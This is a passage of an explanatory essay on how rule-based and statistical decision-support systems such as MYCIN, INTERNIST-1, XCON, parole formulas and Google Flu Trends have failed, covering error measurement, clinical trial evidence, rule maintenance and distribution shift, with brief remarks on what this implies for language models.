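# How rule-based and statistical decision-support systems have failed, and what this implies for current AI

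## What decision-support systems are and how their errors are measured

A decision-support system is a computer system that recommends a decision to a person or makes it in the person's place. Examples include a hospital program that warns a doctor about a drug allergy and a bank program that rejects a loan application before a clerk has seen it. Courts, ambulance services, stock traders and welfare offices also use such systems, and some have done so for decades. Some of these systems have failed badly, and their failures are worth studying now that organisations are handing similar decisions to newer kinds of AI. But a failure is hard to judge by itself, because people also make these decisions badly. An account of a failed system needs some measure of how often it erred and some idea of how a person would have done with the same cases.

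A system that only makes recommendations can, in effect, make the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a bank employee who consults a computer's credit assessment as making a partly automated decision. The employee may simply follow the assessment, for lack of time or to avoid blame if the loan is not repaid.

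### Four families

Decision-support systems differ mainly in where their procedures come from. Some use hand-written rules. The best-known type is the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge to the facts of a case. *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) describes XCON, a commercially successful expert system that configured VAX computers for the manufacturer DEC. Given a customer's order, XCON applied rules about which components were compatible and what the installation site allowed, and produced a configuration that would work.

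A statistical formula relies on counts of what happened in earlier cases. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built for parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s. The input was 21 facts about a prisoner, including his age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess scored each fact 0 or 1, and the output was the total. Of the 68 men with at least 16 facts in their favour, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

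Optimisation programs search many possible plans for the one that scores best on a quantity their builders chose. An ambulance service might give such a program the position of every vehicle and every open call. The program compares ways of assigning vehicles to calls, rejects any that break a constraint (for example, by using a crew at the end of its shift) and returns the assignment with the lowest total travel time.

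In machine learning, the builders supply examples and the program finds the pattern in them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a spam filter. People label many messages as spam or not spam, and the program finds which features go with each label, such as certain phrases or sender addresses. It then uses those features to label new messages. Recht reasonably groups this with Burgess's adding-up, since both turn past frequencies into predictions. The practical difference is size, since anyone can check 21 zeros and ones by hand but nobody can check a model's millions of adjustable numbers that way. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, code or actions in response to instructions, also belong to this family.

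Much of the theory behind decision-support systems is older than the computers that now run them. George Dantzig devised the standard method for linear optimisation problems in 1947, the psychologist Paul Meehl published the case for statistical formulas in 1954, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine, followed in 1958. Two medical systems appeared in the 1970s. MYCIN was a Stanford expert system for helping doctors choose treatments for meningitis and other infections, and the Leeds abdominal pain program calculated diagnoses from the records of earlier patients. Companies adopted many expert systems in the 1980s, and many of these were small. Shadbolt quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who in 1987 described a typical British expert system as one with fewer than 100 rules that ran on a personal computer and found faults in a piece of equipment. Machine learning spread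 in the 2010s as data became plentiful, and language models spread in the 2020s.

### Why institutions wanted them

Decision-support systems appealed to people for reasons besides accuracy. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that a British medical school wrote a program to sort applicants in the 1980s because it had many more applicants than places. Burgess hoped that a score would make parole fairer and less political.

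A formula sometimes made an unpleasant choice easier to defend. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Dawes (1979) recalls proposing a point system to share out fellowship cuts at the University of Oregon. The reply was that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee adopted such a system after finding it politically and ethically impossible to make the cuts by intuition.

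Governments also paid for the adoption of electronic health records. Fewer than 10% of American hospitals had them in 2008. Congress passed financial incentives in 2009, and by 2015, 75% of hospitals had at least a basic system, according to *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020). Doctors now see prompts and warnings within these record systems.

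### Measuring errors

Suppose a system flags people who may have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. A doctor who sees a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the disease is in the population where people use the system.

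Take an invented test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, about 8%. Nothing has malfunctioned. The test errs on one healthy person in ten, and there are 99 healthy people for every sick one. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *p*, the general formula is:

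positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If the same test were used in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its alarms would be correct. At a base rate of 1%, the builders would have to raise specificity to about 99% for half of the alarms to be correct. Accuracy, the share of all people whom the test classifies correctly, does not show how many alarms are false. At the 1% base rate, the invented test classifies about 90% of people correctly, while a system that never raised an alarm would classify about 99% correctly.

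Many systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. For these systems, developers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A change in the base rate alone does not change the AUC, so it is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how likely an alarm is to be correct. The invented test has an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half), yet eleven in every twelve of its alarms are false.

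Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them should have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged but makes all the risks too low. A model that gives everybody the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.5. Poor calibration matters little to a nurse deciding whom to see first, because the nurse needs only the ranking, but a doctor weighing a 5% risk against a drug's side effects needs the probability itself to be accurate.

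All of these numbers make a system look better than it is when its builders compute them on the data they used to build it. External validation, which tests a model on data from places or periods not used to build it, is the stricter check.

### People against formulas

Burgess compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board. When the psychiatrists judged a man likely to violate parole, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. Burgess's rule classified a man as likely to violate if he had fewer than ten favourable factors, and it was also right 51% of the time. For men judged unlikely to violate, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the rule 86%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the rule classified every man.

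Meehl gathered this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant any informal judgement made in a specialist's head. As Recht stresses, Meehl's question was narrow. There had to be only a few possible outcomes, the specialist and the formula had to get the same information, and both had to be judged by their average success. Under these conditions, Meehl found that the formulas seldom did worse than the specialists and often did much better.

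Later pooled analyses supported his conclusion. Grove and colleagues (2000) assembled 136 comparisons of human and mechanical prediction. According to Recht, mechanical methods were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found similar results across 48 predictions, with formulas ahead in 52%, the two level in 38%, and clinicians ahead in 10%. Ties are thus about as common as wins for the formula. Since a formula is usually cheaper to run than a specialist, a tie may be enough reason to use the formula.

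Dawes showed that a formula can predict better than experts even when its weights are not the best ones. In a proper linear model, the weight of each factor is chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. In an improper one, the weights are set some other way, such as making them all equal. Dawes used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college to predict how professors at Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Fitted weights reached 0.38 on students outside the fitting sample, and equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Formulas also did better in a larger study that Dawes cites, in which 29 clinical psychologists used personality test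 results to try to tell neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients. The psychologists' average correlation with the later diagnosis was 0.28, compared with 0.34 for equal weights and 0.46 for fitted ones, and none of the 29 beat the fitted formula.

Dawes's explanation is that people, especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. Equal weights work so well because fitted weights are unstable in small samples (Dawes wants 15 or 20 cases per factor before trusting them), and because any weights with the right sign give fairly similar rankings.

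Early critics said the researchers had picked the wrong experts. Dawes answered that nobody had found better ones in 25 years. He also pointed to 43 loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time. Only nine officers were more accurate. A university dean objected that the formulas were weak too, and that a correlation of 0.4 was no great gain over the committee's 0.2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict what the formulas missed, when much of it may be chance.

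A deeper objection is that a group's average may not apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of similar delinquents do. The statistician Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument by saying that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past experience is worthless too. Meehl himself gave the best-known example of the problem. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so any human observer would disregard the table. Meehl accepted that people notice such exceptions, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one. That is a fair demand, but an institution can meet it only if it logs every override and its outcome.

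Recht himself objects that the way the contest is scored favors statistical prediction, and he has a short proof. Suppose we sort the cases into groups with identical recorded data, so that everyone in a group must get the same prediction. Let *q* be the fraction of a group in which the outcome occurs, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the result is *y* (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if not). The average penalty in the group is then *q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0), which depends on the individuals only through *q*. If the penalty is squared error, the best prediction is *q*. So once everyone agrees to judge predictions by averages over the same data, a statistical procedure wins "almost by definition".

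The proof, though, concerns the best possible rule, worked out with the outcomes already known. A real formula has to estimate *q* from past cases, and it goes wrong if future cases differ. So the proof does not explain why crude formulas beat actual experts. Explaining that requires something like Dawes's account of how badly people combine information. Recht is persuasive about the limits of the result, which does not cover questions with open-ended answers or facts that nobody recorded. Meehl never proposed doing without clinicians. Recht adds that heavy reliance on mechanical rules can weaken the skill of the people who follow them, a harm that comparisons of accuracy do not measure.

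### What trials in medicine found

A formula that predicts better than a doctor on old records may still do nothing for patients. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, note that AI models do well on past data in that field, but that few have been used by clinicians and had their effect on care evaluated. Many trials have tested older, simpler systems. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 of them, with 1.2 million patients, in which some doctors saw on-screen prompts and others worked as usual. The prompts raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the control groups a median of 39% got that care, so a typical system raised the figure to about 45%, and most patients still went without it. Thirty trials also measured clinical results, such as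 whether patients reached a blood pressure target, and the median gain in those results was 0.3 percentage points. A quarter of the trials reported gains in recommended care of 10 points or more, including one of 62, and the researchers could not work out what most of these trials had in common.

*Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large review. It covers 74 randomised trials, 59 of which included decision support, and reports odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and higher is better. The odds ratio was 1.46 for safer prescribing and 1.77 for other safety steps, such as timely tests. In the trials with a low risk of bias, these fell to 1.27 and 1.40. Decision support without audit and feedback (regular reviews of a clinic's own safety data) had an odds ratio of 1.21 for prescribing. If 40% of patients would have had the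 right prescription anyway, an odds ratio of 1.21 raises that to about 45%, which is close to the effect Kwan and colleagues found. Twelve trials measured harm, such as unplanned hospital admissions, and their combined odds ratio was 1.17 in favour of the digital tools. For the five most reliable of these trials it was 1.18, but with a range of uncertainty that just reaches 1. The reviewers also saw signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

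Newer AI has had similar results so far, with a few exceptions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials, of which 22 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, usually a step in the process of care. Over 90% of the patients came from one British trial of AI stethoscopes, which did not significantly change the number of new heart failure diagnoses. AI systems that read heart images cut major cardiac events by about a quarter, though the reviewers rate the certainty of all their pooled evidence as low or very low. A second review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), includes an American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The review contrasts systems built into the clinical routine with those that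 only issue passive alerts. The median system therefore does little for patients, though a good one may help them a lot.

### Four things called failure

People use the word "failure" for quite different events, which causes some of the confusion about the record of decision-support systems. The simplest kind of failure is a wrong output, such as a missed case, a false alarm, or an unworkable plan.

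A decision-support system can also fail when its output is right, because people misuse it or never look at it. Kouri and colleagues (2022), whose figures the website Healthcare Economist reports, put the average uptake of clinical systems at 34%. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake, so a trial that found no benefit may well have tested a system that hardly anyone used.

A system can also do harm while meeting its target. The British medical school's program performed well when measured against past admissions, but it reproduced the choices of earlier selectors, who had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background.

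Finally, institutions abandon systems, sometimes good ones. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor drop the formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had been found to make fewer. Four of the six landmark systems in Shadbolt's history never got past the prototype stage. Switching a system off can also be dangerous. *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) mentions a disabled system that may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose. In connection with that case, NHS England raised alert fatigue, in which too many warnings make people less responsive to them. A better model would not have helped in that case, just as staff training would not have fixed the medical school's program.

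A collection of notorious cases can't provide a failure rate, in any sense of the term, because there is no census of systems. Twenty disasters would be an appalling record for 40 systems and a very good one for 40,000. The cases are also a biased sample, since courts, auditors and journalists investigate harm, and a program that has sorted invoices correctly for twenty years attracts no inquiry. Published trials probably have the opposite bias and make systems look better than they are, if the small trials that Tsang and colleagues suspect are missing do exist. The human errors that a system prevented mostly leave no trace. Notorious cases are good evidence of how a particular system went wrong, because a disaster is often the only occasion on which outsiders get to read the code and the internal correspondence.

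## Hand-written rules that missed cases and cost too much to maintain

Outsiders could learn how expert systems failed without waiting for a disaster, because the builders of the best-known ones published their rules, their test results and quite often their regrets. These builders kept finding that rules that suited the cases the specialists had in mind went wrong on others, and that keeping thousands of rules up to date took a great deal of skilled work.

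### Rules, facts and conflicts

An expert system stores general rules separately from the facts of the current case. A program called the interpreter applies the rules in cycles. In each cycle, it finds every rule whose conditions match the facts, picks one and carries out its action, which usually adds a fact. The new fact may meet the conditions of other rules, so the interpreter runs another cycle. It stops when it has a recommendation or when no rule matches.

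Take an invented system for treating sore throats, which starts with rules A, B and C.

| Rule | If the patient | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | has a throat swab positive for streptococcus | record a bacterial infection |
| B | has a bacterial infection | recommend penicillin tablets |
| C | has a bacterial infection and is allergic to penicillin | recommend erythromycin |
| D (added later) | has a bacterial infection, is under 12 and cannot swallow tablets | recommend penicillin syrup |

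A seven-year-old has a positive swab, a penicillin allergy and trouble swallowing tablets. At first only rule A matches, and it adds the bacterial infection to the facts. Now B and C both match. This interpreter applies the rule with the most conditions, because a specific rule is probably an exception to a general one. C has two conditions and B has one, so the child gets erythromycin, a different antibiotic.

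Then a doctor complains that small children can't swallow the tablets, so someone adds rule D, which is sensible for the children its author had in mind. But D has three conditions, so it overrides C for this child, and the system recommends penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Nobody changed rule C, and rule D looks fine by itself. The author could add "and is not allergic to penicillin" to D, but only if they thought of allergies. Ten yes-or-no facts can occur in 1,024 combinations, and 20 in more than a million.

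Real systems had subtler ways of choosing between rules. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the program that became XCON, describes an interpreter that chose one rule over another if the first used all the facts the second used, plus others. That test would not put either C or D ahead of the other, so the choice would depend on some other tie-breaker.

MYCIN, the Stanford program for treating infections, ran its rules backwards. With the sore-throat rules, it would start from the question of which drug to give, find that B and C both depend on a bacterial infection, find that A can establish one, and ask the doctor for the swab result. MYCIN also attached a certainty factor to each rule. For evidence *e* in favour of a conclusion *h*, this was roughly

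(*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of *h* before the evidence and *P*(*h*|*e*) the probability after it. If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 60%, the factor is 0.5, because the finding closes half the gap to certainty.

MYCIN's builders hoped that experts could write its rules one at a time. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book on the project, concedes that it was not so simple. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a combined certainty factor below 0.2. If two rules each gave streptococcus a factor of 0.1, the total was 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the program left it off the list of organisms to treat. A third rule with the same factor would raise the total to 0.27 and add streptococcus to the list. Some of the team therefore checked each new rule against the existing ones before choosing its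 factor, while others thought this was unnecessary.

### MYCIN's good advice

The best test of MYCIN, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), was unusually carefully designed. A doctor who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital. Each case got ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and eight came from people at Stanford, including five faculty specialists in infectious disease and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the writers was a program.

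The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists, 57.5% for the actual treatment and 30% for the student. MYCIN also chose a drug that worked against the responsible organism in every treatable case, as did three of the faculty specialists. But it received only 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, against 50 for the best specialist, and the test covered only ten patients. The raters also disagreed among themselves. In one case, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as four of them had, and the four who preferred to add a second drug marked its choice unacceptable. MYCIN seems to have been about as good as Stanford's specialists at treating meningitis, but the test could not show how it would treat patients with other illnesses.

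No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the team's book, gives "mundane reasons". Most doctors were content with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, including many laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two medical collaborators were also leaving, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to a better design. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, cites legal concerns as well as slow data entry, but the team does not list legal concerns among its reasons.

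Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978. Within five years, a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules were out of date. Its successor, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer chemotherapy, and Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of it in 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes filling in a screen that looked like the paper form it replaced. The team had chosen a subject in which written treatment protocols already contained most of the rules.

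### A program for all of internal medicine

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of internal medicine with a program named INTERNIST-1. Writing its profiles of more than 500 diseases took 15 person-years. The profiles drew on about 3,550 possible findings, such as symptoms and test results.

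Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, set out the scoring in full. A disease gains points for each finding it explains, from 1 for a very common finding to 80 for one that occurs in no other disease. It loses points for findings that it normally produces but the patient lacks, and for findings that it leaves unexplained. The program accepts the top-scoring disease if it is at least 90 points ahead of its competitors, the other diseases that account for the same findings. It then removes the findings that disease explains and starts again on the rest. This lets it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it cannot withdraw a diagnosis it has already made.

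Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Pathologists had confirmed most of the 43 main diagnoses in these cases. The researchers compared the program's performance with that of the hospital's own doctors and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
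|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, firm or tentative | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 diagnosed cases nearly as well as the hospital's doctors but much less well than the discussants. However, Miller and colleagues had dropped 23 of the 42 cases they looked at because the program had no profile of at least one of the main diseases. They considered this fair, since INTERNIST-1 can't name a disease that nobody has entered, but a hospital can't sort its patients that way in advance. They estimated that the profiles covered 70 to 75% of the main diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, the chance that the profiles cover all three diseases of a patient who has three is 0.75³, or 42%.

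The most common fault the three builders found in their own program, with six instances, was crediting a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program diagnosed a brain disorder that follows liver failure and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium helps to bring on that disorder, so it needed its own explanation, but the disease profiles did not distinguish causes from effects. INTERNIST-1 also did not represent anatomy or the order of events. It could not distinguish a swollen pancreas pressing on a patient's stomach from a swollen liver doing the same, and it diagnosed liver cancer in someone with pancreatitis. When two findings nearly always occur together, it counted both in full, which favoured the most common explanation. Correcting a few numbers would not have fixed these faults, and the builders concluded that the program was too unreliable for clinical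 use.

They planned a successor that would represent causes properly. Commercial diagnostic programs later reached doctors, and *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994) tested four of them on 105 hard cases and found that none was best overall.

### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON had an easier subject than medicine, because Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) designed the computers that the rules described. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Three attempts to check the orders with conventional software had failed. McDermott, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a first version with about 250 rules in three person-months, and it configured simple orders correctly. Five months later it had 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for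 the basic task.

DEC tested the larger version in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent an hour or more checking each result and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human configurers worked out. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, reports that by 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, faster and more accurately than before. The usual estimate of the savings, $25 million a year, is best treated as rough. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, repeats it along with a count of 80,000 orders by 1986, but only as what people estimated at the time.

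XCON was also expensive. By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into it. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a DEC employee, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for this work.

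*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports the figures that made XCON a standard warning about maintenance. XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or around 12 every working day. Any of the 19 million pairs of rules might interact. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

Much of this change came from the computers rather than the rules. DEC kept bringing out new components, and XCON had to be updated to cover each one before anyone could order it. When AT&T built a program to configure its telephone equipment, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), found that knowledge about some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. A company with such products has to update its configuration program constantly,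 whatever language the program is in, though the format of the rules affects how much each update costs. Statistical models also go out of date, but their builders can refit them to new data.

DEC responded by beginning to rewrite XCON in a new rule language, RIME. In the old version, the order of steps depended on how the conditions of many rules interacted, and maintainers had to work it out from the code. In RIME, programmers had to make this structure explicit by assigning each rule a place in a particular step of the task. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues judged how much easier the new version might be to maintain while DEC was still writing it, so their study does not measure what the redesign saved.

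AT&T went further by writing its product knowledge mainly as descriptions of a valid machine, in a language that checked them for contradictions, often before anyone ran the program. Orders that had taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory could now go there at the push of a button. Checking for contradictions would not catch rule D in the sore-throat system, though, unless someone had also written down that patients with a penicillin allergy must never get penicillin.

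### Brittleness, the bottleneck and Cyc

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) attributed these troubles to two limits. One was brittleness, the sudden failure of a program on problems its builders had not foreseen. They quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who wrote that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations". McCarthy had shown this by telling MYCIN that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid around a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted the answer. Its builders had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently none connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

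The other limit was the labour of getting knowledge into the program, known in the field as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. McDermott's method was typical. He showed the program's output to DEC's experts, asked about anything they disliked, and got several new rules from each conversation. The experts could not write everything down beforehand because they tended to remember an exception only when they saw the program get it wrong. The MYCIN team found that the harder the subject, the less time its experts could spare. The team also had no method for reconciling experts who thought in different terms, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

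Lenat and colleagues proposed to solve both problems with one very large knowledge base, which they planned to build over ten years at a research consortium in Texas. It would hold the kind of facts found in an encyclopedia, and also those an encyclopedia omits because every reader knows them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. When a program's specialized knowledge ran out, it would fall back on this general knowledge, as people do. It could also use analogies. For example, if the knowledge base recorded that treating an infection resembles fighting a war, and had a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, the program could suggest a medical counterpart. New knowledge would become easier to add as the base grew, because staff could copy a similar entry and edit it.

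One of their examples gives some idea of how much work this would take. An encyclopedia might mention that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things this could mean. For instance, the wings might be short in centimetres, short next to the wings of other water birds, or small for the bird's body by the standards of water birds. They decided the third of these was intended, and gave each of the six meanings its own kind of entry.

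The work went on far longer than ten years. It moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994, and Lenat led it until he died in 2023. By then its staff had entered millions of statements by hand. Cyc found some paying users, but it did not become the common foundation for other people's programs, and it never learned mostly on its own. This counts heavily against the hope that adding knowledge by hand would soon become quick, though it does not prove that the idea was impossible.

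### Why the industry shrank

Companies that sold expert systems and the tools for building them began to decline in the late 1980s. The technical explanation, based on XCON and Cyc, is that a small set of rules is cheap to maintain but fails in cases the rules don't cover, while a larger set handles more cases but costs too much to keep correct.

People who built these systems also described commercial difficulties while business was still growing. At DEC, according to Polit, several groups competed for the few trained AI researchers, and one group depended on other departments for its budget, which favoured quick results over lasting ones. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, who surveyed real projects, thought the word "expert" did damage. DEC, for example, nearly cancelled XCON's predecessor three times because it kept making mistakes that a new employee would also have made. Lisp, the favoured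 programming language, was another handicap. DEC had to rewrite XCON's rule interpreter in a faster language, and the first version of an oil exploration program was so slow that it delayed the experts it was meant to help. The makers of special Lisp computers then lost most of their market to cheaper general-purpose machines.

The technical explanation can't be complete, because DEC had one of the largest rule bases anywhere and kept paying to maintain it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik called the upkeep expensive but well worth it. The cost of maintaining rules depends mainly on how often the subject changes, while the savings depend on how many cases the system handles. DEC could spread its costs over tens of thousands of orders. A firm with equally changeable products but only a few hundred orders would have had most of the costs and little of the benefit, so the technical problem would also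 have been the commercial one. Rules survived in ordinary business software, such as AT&T's program, and in systems that calculate welfare payments.

### What language models change

The MYCIN team considered having a program learn medicine from journal articles, but gave up the idea because rewriting the articles in a form the program could process looked like as much work as writing the rules. Language models have removed that obstacle because they can be trained on textbooks and articles as they are, without interviews. Training also gives them much of the common sense that Cyc's staff typed in by hand. Given a man's medical record that mentions amniotic fluid, a current model will normally flag it as a likely error.

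Organisations still have to tell a model what they want, and they mostly do it in writing. A company that uses a language model for customer service gives it standing instructions about refunds, tone and when to pass a customer to a human. Many of these instructions are if-then rules in plain English. Staff add more when something goes wrong, much as McDermott did, and a new instruction can change the outcome of cases its author never considered.

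A model can settle some of these conflicts with general knowledge. Given the sore-throat rules as instructions, it would probably avoid the mistake with rule D, because it has learned that penicillin syrup contains penicillin. General knowledge helps less when the conflict is about what the organisation itself wants. Suppose a shop's instructions promise a refund on anything returned within 14 days, and someone later adds that opened software is never refundable. If a customer returns opened software on the third day, the model can't work out from textbooks which instruction the shop would put first. Developers train models to put a company's instructions ahead of a customer's, but that doesn't help here because both instructions came from the shop.

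Such a conflict is also harder to trace than it was in XCON, where a maintainer could list the rules that had matched an order and work out why one had been applied. A language model has no such list, and its stated reason for a decision may not be the real cause. It will also usually produce some answer where an expert system with no matching rule would stop. The people who write its instructions therefore have to look for conflicts by running cases, and DEC's 1979 test is a better example to follow than INTERNIST-1's. DEC ran the latest 50 orders without selecting among them, corrected the errors and reran the orders that had failed. Unselected cases are the most likely to include a situation that the instruction writers forgot.

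## Models that went out of date

DEC's staff usually knew when XCON needed new rules, because they knew when the company was about to sell a new component. People who use a statistical model seldom get such notice. The model produces equally plausible numbers whether or not the patterns in its old data still hold. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it later processes.

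### What can change

Let *x* be the facts a model receives about a case and *y* the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of facts and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*)

Predictive models estimate *P*(*y*|*x*), the probability of the outcome in a given kind of case. *P*(*x*) is how often each kind of case occurs.

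If only *P*(*x*) changes, the mix of cases is different, but cases with the same facts are as likely as before to have a given outcome. For example, a hospital opens a maternity ward, and a model built mostly on data from elderly patients starts scoring young women. This does little harm if the model's estimates for young women are accurate, but the builders may have had data on too few young women to make them so.

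If *P*(*y*|*x*), the probability of an outcome given the facts, changes, the same facts no longer predict the same outcome. For example, after a laboratory replaces a machine, a reading that used to indicate disease may be normal. A model trained only on readings from the old machine would still treat that reading as a sign of disease, however much data it had.

Sometimes only the frequency of the outcome changes, while cases with each outcome look the same as before. In winter, more coughing patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer. The correct probability for a given set of symptoms then changes in a predictable way, so the builders can adjust the old model. If the base rate goes from *p* to *p*′, then

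new odds = old odds × [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose certain symptoms mean a 50% risk of flu when 10% of patients have it. When only 1% have it, the same symptoms mean a risk of about 8%. In real cases, a change like this tends to happen together with others, and people argue for years about which one caused the model's errors.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures come out a week or two late. In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from web searches about a day after each week ended. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain how staff at Google built it. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches, and a program picked out those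 that had risen and fallen most closely with the CDC's figures. It settled on 45. If *q* is the share of all searches that were for these terms and *v* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *a* + *b* log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

with *a* and *b* fitted to past seasons.

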